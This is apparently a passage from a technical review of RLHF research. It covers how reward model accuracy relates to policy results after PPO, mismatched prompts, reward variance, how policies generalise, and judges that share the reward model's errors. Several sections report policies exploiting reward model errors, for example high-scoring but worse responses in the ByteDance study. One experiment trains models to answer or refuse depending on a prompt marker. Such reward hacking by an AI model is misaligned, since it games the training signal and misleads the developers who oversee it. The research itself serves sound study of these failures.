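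These reward models had trained on the Tulu mixture, where the PPO prompts came from, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain this result. In another experiment, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives. This preference is a possible cause, since a Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style instead of towards better answers, but the paper does not test whether this happened in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

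The two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data faced unfamiliar prompts during PPO, because that data did not include the Tulu mixture. They started from the right base model, but their policies scored only 57.0 and 58.5. A reward model trained on both Skywork's data and the Tulu mixture, with the same base model and training settings as the better of the two, produced a policy that scored 60.4. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts.

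The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, however. Skywork's mixture has about 80,000 pairs, less than a third as many as Tulu's, and they come from existing preference datasets with their own responses and labels. The Tulu mixture also includes responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that PPO then trained. A reward model trained only on Skywork data therefore wasn't trained on the PPO prompts or this policy's style of answering, and its preference labels came from different sources. Any of these differences could account for a loss of two or three points.

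### Changing only the PPO prompts

A cleaner experiment keeps the reward model fixed and changes the prompts used for reinforcement learning. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* with Tulu 2 13B, a 2023 policy model based on Llama 2. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs or a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs.

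The first PPO runs used UltraFeedback prompts, which all four reward models had been trained on. Before PPO, the policy scored 46.0% on GSM, a test of school-level math word problems, and its overall average was 56.8.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | GSM after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0% |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0% |
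| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0% |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5% |

The reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench gave the lowest average after PPO, although the four averages are only 1.2 points apart. As in the later RewardBench 2 experiment, clear differences between reward models in direct tests nearly disappeared after PPO. Only the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave a higher PPO average than the smallest reward model, and most of its advantage came from GSM.

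Ivison and colleagues then asked whether prompts closer to the test would help. They ran PPO with each reward model on three small sets of prompts: GSM's training questions, math prompts from other datasets, and a random sample from UltraFeedback. They then tested each policy on GSM.

With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, training the policy on either set of mathematics prompts led to worse results on GSM, a mathematics test, than training it on the UltraFeedback sample of general requests. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the reward model generalised poorly to prompts it had not seen in training. The policy's own difficulty with new subjects is an unlikely reason, since general requests are even further from GSM than mathematics prompts are.

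The 70B reward models did much better when the prompts closely matched the test. With GSM's training questions, both improved the policy significantly, and the best run raised its GSM score from 46% to 62%. Only part of that gain came from the matched prompts, because the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback had raised the score to 58% with the full set of UltraFeedback prompts. The 62% may also be slightly too high, because it is the best of several single runs.

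Using a larger reward model did not entirely solve the problem. The 70B UltraFeedback reward model still made poor use of the mathematics prompts from other datasets, and so did the 13B model trained on the mixture, in which only about 7,000 of the 260,000 pairs were mathematics. For GSM, a developer could avoid the problem by checking final answers with a verifier, since the training questions come with solutions. The experiment is more relevant to subjects without such a check.

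A broader mix of prompts didn't help either. Ivison and colleagues added 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback's, then drew a random sample of the original size from the combined pool. Compared with UltraFeedback prompts alone, the overall average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. Mathematics and coding scores rose in some runs and fell in others. Their explanation is that UltraFeedback is already diverse, so adding more mathematics and code mainly took prompts away from other tasks.

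One result is too large for that explanation. With a policy based on Llama 3 8B and the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the average score was 65.8 with UltraFeedback prompts but 58.9 with mixed prompts, which is below the policy's 61.3 before PPO. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The paper says only that mixed prompts did not improve performance. A single run can fail for many reasons, but this one shows that the loss can be much larger than half a point.

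### Staying with familiar prompts

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) describe reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that went through RLHF before further training on mathematics and code. They report that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, because the reward signal became inaccurate or misleading. For their final RLHF runs, they therefore used only prompts from the preference dataset, which had about 82,000 pairs.

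The team also left out the preference dataset's prompts on mathematics and competitive programming. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%. Reward models judge answers in these subjects less reliably than verifiers, which are programs that check answers, so the team used verifiers to train the model on these subjects in separate stages.

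Wang and colleagues report the collapse as an observation from practice, with no comparison showing how often it happened or how unfamiliar the prompts were. Their setup may also have made it more likely. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group average. They also removed the KL penalty, which they elsewhere recommend restoring when RLHF collapses early. A standard PPO run with the penalty might be less likely to collapse on unfamiliar prompts.

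Wang and colleagues found evidence that larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses from the policy. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the 7B reward model, responses grew longer, and the policy's score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, dropped substantially when the scoring corrected for style. With the 72B reward model, response length stayed much more stable and the AIME 2025 score was about 3% higher. The two reward models had been only about 3 points apart on the original RewardBench, at 92.0 and 95.2. These results do not show that larger reward models also cope better with unfamiliar prompts, although the experiments with 70B reward models on GSM questions suggest that they do.

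Drawing the reinforcement learning prompts from the preference data leaves the large supply of unlabelled prompts unused. A compromise is to use new prompts from the same source as the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by training reward models on one half of a dataset and policies on the other. None of the failures described here came from that kind of split.

For some subjects, researchers can generate both the prompts and the preference labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for logic puzzles in *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*. Their method, MuseD, starts from a conclusion such as "all A are D" and works backwards, splitting it into premises such as "all A are B", "all B are C" and "all C are D". A program can then check which steps of a response are valid, whatever order they come in. The terms are Greek letters or invented words, so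 the model can't answer from general knowledge.

Li and colleagues turned the scored responses into preference pairs for the reward model, which can be trained on these alongside ordinary preference data. They report that RLHF with this data improved logical reasoning on their own puzzles and on other logic tests. The reward model was trained on labelled examples before it scored new responses, whereas the puzzles would have been an unfamiliar domain for one trained on chat. The method requires a reliable way to check the steps.

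### More prompts, same result

Adding a large number of unfamiliar prompts may bring no benefit. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million prompts, mainly on mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing, to the one million they already had. PPO on all six million gave no better results than before. The policy's overall test score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

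To find out why, they looked at how a generative reward model scored the policy's responses to the new prompts. This reward model compares each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known solution. For other tasks, it is the best of several responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, as chosen by an ordinary reward model. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean they were better than the reference answers.

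When the researchers read the responses, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained patterns that raised the score without improving the response. This problem was more common and severe at higher scores. The new prompts had mostly given the policy more opportunities to exploit the reward model's errors.

Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores and added them to the original million. They compared scores within each subject because some subjects tend to score higher than others. They also began reinforcement learning with coding prompts, then added mathematics and finally everything else, because tests and known answers make the early rewards harder to exploit. Together, the two changes consistently improved on PPO with the original prompts, by 1.1 points in one comparison.

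This selection method needs no human labels, so it is easier to apply than Lu and colleagues' filtering by human disagreement. But a low score may mean that the prompt is hard and useful, or that it is so unclear that no good answer exists. The failure of the larger dataset shows that the number of prompts did not limit the result. It does not directly test unfamiliar prompts, because the paper does not separate prompts that resemble the reward model's training data from those that do not.

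### Why two equally accurate reward models can train different policies

Best-of-N and benchmark accuracy both depend only on the order of the reward model's scores, so it makes sense that accuracy predicts best-of-N performance well. PPO also depends on the size of the score gaps between the responses that the policy writes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's likely responses. The reward variance, which measures how widely the scores for one instruction vary over the policy's responses, is then low. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another.

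A simple case shows why. Take one instruction, leave out the KL penalty, and suppose that the policy sets the probability $\pi(y)$ of each response $y$ through an adjustable number $z_y$, with a higher $z_y$ making the response more probable (a softmax). The average reward is $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over the policy's responses. A response becomes more probable only to the extent that its score is above that average. If all the scores are the same, every derivative is zero and the policy learns nothing from this instruction. In general, the length of the whole gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores.

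Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, and the policy is equally likely to write a good letter, an adequate one or a bad one. Their true quality is 10, 9 and 0, so average quality starts at 6.3. The table compares three invented reward models. Its last column gives the average quality of the policy that maximizes the usual objective with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. That policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

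| Reward model | Scores for the good, adequate and bad letters | Pairs ranked correctly | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 3 of 3 | 10.0 |
| B | 0.02, 0, −0.02 | 3 of 3 | 7.6 |
| C | 0.9, 1, −1 | 2 of 3 | 9.1 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but training with B initially pushes the policy towards the good letter only a fiftieth as strongly as training with A. Even after unlimited training, the policy trained with B would write the bad letter 21% of the time, because the KL penalty outweighs B's small differences in score. Model C is less accurate than B because it scores the adequate letter above the good one. Training with C still produces a better policy, because C scores both letters well above the bad one.

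Multiplying all of B's scores by 50 would solve the problem for this instruction. But if B separated good and bad answers to programming questions by 3 points, those gaps would grow to 150 points and dominate the training. B could have learned to score good code well above bad code but good cover letters only slightly above bad ones. A benchmark that counts only correct rankings would still give it a perfect score on both tasks.

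GRPO, however, usually divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so models A and B would give identical training signals for a group containing one of each letter. This helps if B's small differences are meaningful, but if they are noise, GRPO amplifies them to the size of a real difference. That may be one reason unfamiliar prompts are harmful in such a setup.

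Developers can measure reward variance on the reinforcement learning set without labels, by sampling several responses to each instruction and scoring them. A low value suggests that this policy will learn little from the reward model on those instructions. A high value does not show that the reward model is accurate, since one that gives higher scores to long answers would also produce widely varying scores. In one of RewardBench 2's six domains, which has questions with several correct answers, part of the score depends on whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct answers.

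### Predicting human preference after training

Accuracy can be a better guide when the test resembles the final use. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train policies on response pairs labelled by different reward models, then had Chatbot Arena users vote on the policies' answers. They compared many measures of the reward models with these votes. Some correlated with the votes, especially accuracy on human-labelled pairs.

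DPO on labelled pairs is closer to best-of-N than to PPO, because the reward model only ranks a fixed set of responses. It never scores new responses from a policy that has learned to exploit its errors. This may explain why accuracy was more informative in the DPO experiments than in the PPO experiments.

Malik and colleagues report results on the human preference test from Frick and colleagues' benchmark for their 17 PPO runs, so the two studies can be compared. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy on that test and the policy's average score after PPO is 0.89 over all the runs, but −0.29 without the three reward models trained on flipped preferences. The negative correlation is compatible with the Chatbot Arena result, because the PPO scores mostly come from tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, while the Arena measures which answers people like.

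The ranking of reward models can also depend on the test. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments with UltraFeedback prompts, the 70B reward model trained on the mixture gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by GPT-4 (31.6%, compared with about 26% for the others), but its average over all the tests was among the lowest. When they trained their best policy for three passes over the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, while performance on precise instructions peaked halfway through the first pass and performance on mathematics peaked at the end of it. The reward model in that run had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so the policy was trained on the preferences of the same model that judged the chat test.

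## Policy quality on new instructions

A policy model must answer new instructions at two stages. When reinforcement learning starts, the supervised fine-tuned model gets instructions that its fine-tuning did not include. After training, users send requests that no training stage included. Good answers at the start of reinforcement learning don't guarantee good answers to users, because reinforcement learning can correct the policy only on the instructions used in that stage.

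### The policy at the start of reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues' policy model kept 96% of its score between segments of Stack Exchange. Scores can fall much further when the subject changes. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model from 2025 with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 chat conversations. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 71.6% to 46.2%. Fine-tuning the same model on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, from 43.4% to 10.1%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so forgetting the science can't fully explain the drop, and the fine-tuned model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

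A weak starting policy does less harm than a weak reward model, because PPO keeps training the policy while the reward model stays fixed. But PPO can reinforce only the answers that the policy writes. In Yin and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the policy wrote about 12 responses to each prompt over all of training. If each response has a 10% chance of being good, the chance that at least one of the 12 is good is 72%. If each has a 1% chance, it is only 11%. Learning from similar prompts improves these odds, but if the policy almost never answers some kind of instruction well, PPO has few good answers to reinforce.

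### From Reddit posts to news articles

The easiest test for a policy after reinforcement learning uses new instructions of the same kind as those it was trained on. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that, for linear reward models and data that cover the relevant features well, the gap between performance on the training data and on new data is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. Such guarantees normally assume that the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't cover a policy trained on instructions from one source and used on instructions from another.

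Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of that harder case at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first on the posters' own summaries and then with PPO, using a reward model trained on about 65,000 human comparisons. On new Reddit posts, contractors preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

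OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* took models trained to summarize Reddit posts and tested them, without further training, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The articles were more than twice as long as the posts and very different in style. Contractors rated the summaries from 1 to 7 and gave the RLHF models clearly higher ratings than the supervised models trained on the same posts. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although the RLHF model's summaries were only about half as long.

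The reward model also transferred well to news summaries. Its 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with the contractors on 66.5% of comparisons, nearly as often as the contractors agreed with each other (66.9%). The 1.3-billion-parameter version agreed with them on 62.4%. The result is much better than most transfers between general preference datasets, possibly because only the subject changed and the task stayed the same.

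Three details weaken the conclusion about the policy. The models' pretraining data included news articles, so only the later training stages lacked news. OpenAI reports that its summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries at equal length, but the contractors preferred even the first three sentences of an article to those references. The supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users wrote, whereas the reward model's comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford an equivalent set of high-quality summaries for the supervised models, so comparing the policy with those models does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of data quality.

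The RLHF models were already ahead on Reddit posts, so their higher rating on news may simply be the same lead carried over. That lead is useful to a developer, but it does not mean that RLHF "generalises better" in the sense of losing less quality when the instructions change.

### Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a supervised model, best-of-16 sampling from that model, and a PPO-trained model, all based on the first LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with reference responses, giving one win rate for familiar kinds of instruction and another for new ones. Their "generalisation gap" is the drop from the first to the second. A model that falls from 70% to 60% has a larger gap than one that falls from 50% to 42%, but it is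 still better on both kinds of instruction.

For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues again trained on Reddit posts and tested on news. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then the supervised model. All three lost a similar amount of quality on news, so RLHF kept its lead over the supervised model but didn't generalise better in the narrow sense of losing less quality.

Best-of-16 and the supervised model lose the same amount of quality on news summaries. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to choose among the supervised model's summaries, so it should lose more if the reward model also gets worse on news. The reward model's accuracy did fall, from 75.8% to 71.6%, but human judges also agree with each other less often on the news summaries. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the supervised model probably caused the whole loss.

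The experiments on general instructions used the models released with AlpacaFarm and three test sets. One set was generated the same way as the training instructions. AlpacaEval collects instructions from other public datasets, and each request in Sequential Instructions involves several steps. RLHF had the highest win rate on all three. Its generalisation gap was about the same as the other methods' on AlpacaEval but much smaller on Sequential Instructions.

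Even on AlpacaEval, RLHF had a slight advantage in a direct comparison, with a win rate against the supervised model about 3.5 points higher than on the familiar instructions. The abstract states that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly for larger shifts, while the discussion calls the results mixed after accounting for performance on familiar instructions. The discussion is the better guide because the evidence for larger shifts comes from one test set, and because the RLHF models tended to write longer responses, which may help with requests that have several steps.

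RLHF made summaries less diverse. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the wording and meaning varied. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it had developed a general style. The two models did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, how often the summaries contradicted or implied each other. The team could not confirm the loss of diversity for general instructions, where responses are longer and the measures may not suit them.

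In their experiments, a larger KL penalty lowered both quality and diversity, even though it holds the policy closer to the more diverse supervised model. They leave the reason open. The next year, the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) listed both strong generalisation to new prompts and low output diversity as characteristics of RLHF models.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

These early studies changed the training method but not the reinforcement learning instructions. Yin and colleagues varied the instructions and the reward separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning, and used PPO with 5,000 prompts from one of three pools or a mixture:

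- Mathematics: competition problems from the same collection as MATH500.
- Web: questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly scientific and technical.
- Chat: prompts from UltraFeedback, without reference answers.

The reward came from either a verifier or Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses without a reference answer. The open-ended test was AlpacaEval 2, measured by win rate corrected for response length. Each table cell gives MATH500 accuracy first and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate second. The untrained model scored 71.6% on MATH500 and 4.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

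| Prompts | Verifier where answers are known | Reward model for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.8% / 29.9% | 78.8% / 34.3% |
| Web | 77.6% / 35.1% | 78.6% / 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | 81.0% / 46.5% | 78.6% / 54.0% |
| Half web, half chat | 77.6% / 43.6% | Not run |
| Chat | Not possible | 79.2% / 61.2% |

The two runs in the mathematics row used the same 5,000 problems in the same order, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model changed MATH500 by 1 point and AlpacaEval 2 by 4.4 points. On web prompts, the same replacement added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. A reward model therefore helps more when answers can differ in more than the final result.

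Comparing results within a column isolates the effect of the prompts. With the reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rises from 34.3% with mathematics prompts to 47.8% with web prompts and 61.2% with chat prompts, while the MATH500 score hardly changes. With the verifier, switching from mathematics to web prompts raises the win rate by only 5.2 points.

The run with chat prompts and a reward model scored 79.2% on MATH500, and the run with mathematics prompts and a verifier scored 79.8%, a difference of three problems out of 500. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat run led by 31.3 points. The runs differ in both prompts and reward, and the grid only partly separates the two effects. Replacing the verifier with a reward model on mathematics prompts accounts for 4.4 points of the lead, and then switching to chat prompts accounts for the other 26.9. The changes can't be tested in the opposite order because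 chat prompts have no reference answers for a verifier to use.

In the mixed-reward runs (the left column of the half-and-half rows), Yin and colleagues also divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two kinds of reward closer in scale. That may have weakened the training on chat, so the lower AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 46.5% may not come only from using a verifier for the mathematics half.

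Other tests show the same pattern. On HumanEval, a programming test, the untrained model scored 58.5%, the chat run 82.3% and the mathematics run 82.9%. On AIME's competition problems, the verifier kept a small advantage, 14.3% to 11.7%. Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in mathematics and code depend little on the prompts or the reward, while gains in open-ended conversation depend on both.

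### How well the result holds up

The good mathematics results with a reward model seem to conflict with Ivison and colleagues' experiments, where training on mathematics prompts worked poorly with some reward models. But the newer reward model was trained on much broader preference data, which probably included a good deal of technical material. If that data also included UltraFeedback's prompts, the chat pool was not new to the reward model. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat run with two smaller reward models, and the resulting policies scored 78.6% and 80.0% on MATH500 and about 54% on AlpacaEval 2. The result therefore doesn't depend on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. However, all three reward models were trained on the same preference data, so the runs don't test whether one trained on narrower data would do as well.

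The chat pool also contains technical prompts. A language model sorted the prompts by subject and put 24.0% (roughly 1,200) under technology and computing and 4.4% (roughly 220) under mathematics and statistics. The technology prompts are unlikely to explain the programming gains, because the mathematics and web pools contained almost no programming and produced equally large gains on HumanEval. It is harder to rule out that the mathematics prompts contributed to the mathematics gains, but a run with only about 1,000 chat prompts, which would include around 43 on mathematics, already raised MATH500 to 76.4%.

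The AlpacaEval 2 win rates come from judgments by a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, rather than by people. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same runs, the chat run won 21.9% of comparisons and the mathematics run with a verifier won 8.9%. The gap shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0, but the chat run still won more than twice as often. The chat run also led on Arena-Hard, another chat test, by 77.0% to 62.8% after a correction for length and formatting, so longer answers do not explain the whole difference.

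The exact size of the lead is uncertain for another reason. After ten of the fifteen passes over the prompts, the runs using the reward model had similar scores on AlpacaEval 2: 45.1% with chat prompts, 42.5% with half chat and 41.8% with web prompts. Most of the difference appeared in the last five passes. Yin and colleagues repeated only the half-chat run, which scored 52.5% and 54.0%, so the evidence for a smooth rise with more open-ended prompts comes mostly from single runs.

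No run used a KL penalty. That keeps the comparisons fair, but it gave the policies more freedom to exploit errors in the reward model than they would have in the usual RLHF setup. Policies trained with the penalty might transfer better or worse than these did.

Checks on two other starting models tell more about where the gains come from.

| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
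|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 68.4% | 32.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics, verifier | 82.4% | 87.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Chat, reward model | 81.0% | 90.2% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 43.6% | 54.9% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics, verifier | 46.8% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Chat, reward model | 47.2% | 56.7% | 35.1% |

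The larger Qwen model and the Llama model show the same pattern, but the Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions before these runs, gained only a few points in mathematics and code. Training it on mathematics with a verifier barely changed its chat results.

This suggests that much of the transfer in the Qwen runs is a raw text predictor learning to answer questions properly. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored far below its 4-billion-parameter counterpart on HumanEval, which is hard to explain by programming ability. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the 4-billion-parameter base model's responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with about 3% or fewer after reinforcement learning. Almost any sensible prompts and reward could teach a model to stop when it has answered.

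Yin and colleagues argue that reasoning itself improved. On MATH500, they count reasoning errors separately from badly formatted answers, and the chat run lowered them from 26.6% to 20.0%. But their count of reasoning errors includes degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, so the drop is not enough to show that reasoning improved.

Results with many attempts also point to a limit. On three years of AIME problems, the chat run raised the 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy by about half, from 7.7% to 11.7%. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved at least once rose only from 33.3% to 36.7%. Part of the single-attempt gain therefore came from more frequent correct answers on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. A loss of diversity like the one Kirk and colleagues found would also reduce the gain at 32 attempts, because extra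 attempts help less when they resemble each other.

### Gains that stay with the training task

Reinforcement learning can also produce large gains that barely transfer to related tasks. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) studies this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In a typical question, characters enter and leave a room while someone moves an object, and the model has to identify where one of them thinks the object is.

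Sarangi and Salam trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every combination of three such datasets, with 900 training examples from each. The reward came from checking the final answer. They tested the models on held-out questions from the same datasets, on new kinds of question, and on OpenToM, a dataset they had kept out of training.

| Test | Before training, with step-by-step reasoning | After training |
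|---|---|---|
| FANToM, yes-or-no questions | 27.0% | 91.5% (trained on FANToM) |
| HiToM, all levels | 44.4% | 82.9% (trained on HiToM) |
| FANToM, listing the characters who know something | 43.0% | At most 45.9% |
| OpenToM | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% |

The OpenToM scores are consistent with no change, since the margin of error is about 4 points with 100 examples of each of the six question types. Transfer between the training datasets was sometimes negative. After training on ExploreToM, the third dataset, the model's accuracy on FANToM fell from 27% to 14.5%. Even within FANToM, learning to answer yes-or-no questions about conversations hardly helped the model list the people who knew a fact.

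Accuracy did improve on one kind of new question. HiToM's questions have four levels, from what one character believes to what A thinks B thinks C thinks D believes. The HiToM model was trained only on the first three levels, yet its accuracy on the fourth rose from 34.2% to 94.2%. However, it scored only 73.3% on the first and easiest level, and a model that had learned to track beliefs would do better on the easier questions. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned statistical patterns in the stories, which a computer program generates from templates.

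Errors in a reward model cannot explain this failure, because the verifier rewarded correct answers throughout. A policy can score well on an accurate reward using a method that works only on the training instructions, and better preference data would not fix that.

The theory-of-mind experiments differ from those of Yin and colleagues in their starting model, training data and reward. The theory-of-mind model had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from learning how to answer. Its training sets were small and uniform, and many had a fixed set of possible answers, which makes shortcuts easier to find. Yin and colleagues used 5,000 chat prompts covering a dozen subjects, and their reward model judged the whole response. But competition mathematics is also a fairly narrow source, and training on it improved programming in the Qwen base models. The Llama results suggest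 that the starting model accounts for much of the difference. Training both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model on the theory-of-mind data would test this directly.

### Judges that resemble the reward model

A measured gain on new instructions also depends on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggested that a judge trained on the reward model's preference data can miss errors the two share, and a judge derived from the same model as the reward model may miss them too. For example, if the judge and the reward model both give higher scores to long lists, reinforcement learning trains the policy to write long lists, including on new instructions, and the judge's scores make the improvement appear to transfer.

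A simple model makes the effect clear. Let $\Delta q$ be the true improvement in quality and $\Delta e$ the part of the reward gain that comes from exploiting the reward model's errors. If the judge shares a fraction $\lambda$ of those errors, the improvement it reports is

$$\Delta s = \Delta q + \lambda\,\Delta e.$$

In the invented example below, the true improvement mostly disappears on new instructions, but the habits that exploit the reward model remain.

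| Instructions | True improvement | Gain from errors | Unrelated judge ($\lambda = 0$) | Related judge ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| New | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On new instructions, the policy keeps 25% of its improvement when scored by the unrelated judge and 57% when scored by the related judge. The related judge thus overstates both the improvement and the share that carries over, because stylistic habits often transfer more easily than real skill.

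The evaluation in *S2T-RLHF* by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) is a recent example of this weakness. Their method is meant to make PPO more stable by dividing the reward for a response among its sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. They trained Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's HH data with the reward model RM-Gemma-2B. They then used RM-Gemma-7B as the judge to compare the resulting policy with one from ordinary RLHF, both on HH and on four other datasets about toxic language, harmful requests and safety.

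Chen and colleagues describe the judge as independently trained. But the judge and the training reward model are both built on Gemma, and the paper cites the same earlier work for both, so they may well share preference data. The new method also reached a higher training reward than ordinary RLHF. A judge with the same errors as the training reward model would therefore tend to score the new method's responses higher even if they were no better.

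On HH, the new method won 51.1% of comparisons judged by RM-Gemma-7B and ordinary RLHF won 39.5%, a lead of 11.6 points. On the other four datasets, its lead was 3.0 to 9.1 points. The method appears to keep some of its advantage on instructions from new sources.

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge on HH, and it gave their method a larger lead, about 16.5 points. So there is no sign that the related judge exaggerated the result on the training source. But for the other four datasets, they report only RM-Gemma-7B's preferences. A lead of 3 points there could mean that the responses are slightly better, or that they show slightly more of some trait that both reward models score highly. Toxicity and harmful requests also need a more direct measure, such as how often the policy complies with a dangerous request, because a policy can win more comparisons on average and still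 fail badly on a few.

The other experiments are less exposed to this problem. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate the news summaries. Kirk and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences and used GPT-4 to judge the final responses. MATH500 and HumanEval need no judge of style. For open-ended requests, a developer can have two judges of different origin score the same responses on both familiar and new instructions. If most of the gain carries over by the related judge's scores but not by the unrelated judge's, human ratings of a few hundred responses from the new set would be a better use of money than more automatic comparisons.

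## What cross-validation can and cannot establish

A developer who tests a reward model on held-out preference pairs usually wants to know whether it is fit to train a policy on a particular set of instructions. The test gives only an accuracy. Getting from that accuracy to the conclusion takes five premises:

1. The test instructions represent the ones the policy will train on.
2. The labels express the standard that the developer intends.
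3. Average accuracy is the right statistic.
4. The scored responses resemble those the reward model will meet in training.
5. Optimisation will not seek out the reward model's errors.

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation on the preference data tests none of these five premises, so a developer who relies on it assumes all of them. Cross-split and cross-domain tests do check how the reward model handles other instructions.

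### Whether the instructions are representative

This premise is the easiest to meet because developers have the reinforcement learning instructions before training starts, so they can draw a random sample from them for testing and pay to have it labeled. The risk is that they test on a different set and assume it is similar enough.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case with a policy model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, each about half the time. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused if it began with "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions marked A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions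 and fell from 40% to zero on questions marked B. The two sets contained the same questions, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the result.

In another of their experiments, the markers were years. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it performed badly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027.

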